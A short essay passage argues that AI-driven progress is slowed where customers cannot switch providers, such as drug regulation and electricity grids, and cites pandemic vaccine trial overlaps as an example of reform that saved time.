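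Competition works less well where customers cannot go elsewhere. A drug company can't choose a faster regulator for the American market, and a new factory has to connect to the local electricity grid. Change in these cases depends on reform, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also call for. Reform saved a lot of time during the pandemic, when vaccine developers overlapped phases of testing that normally follow one another and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators could allow the same overlap for other promising drugs, but this would waste more money on failures. How soon they would do so depends on politics as much as on AI, and without a recent emergency, a society might take years to agree.
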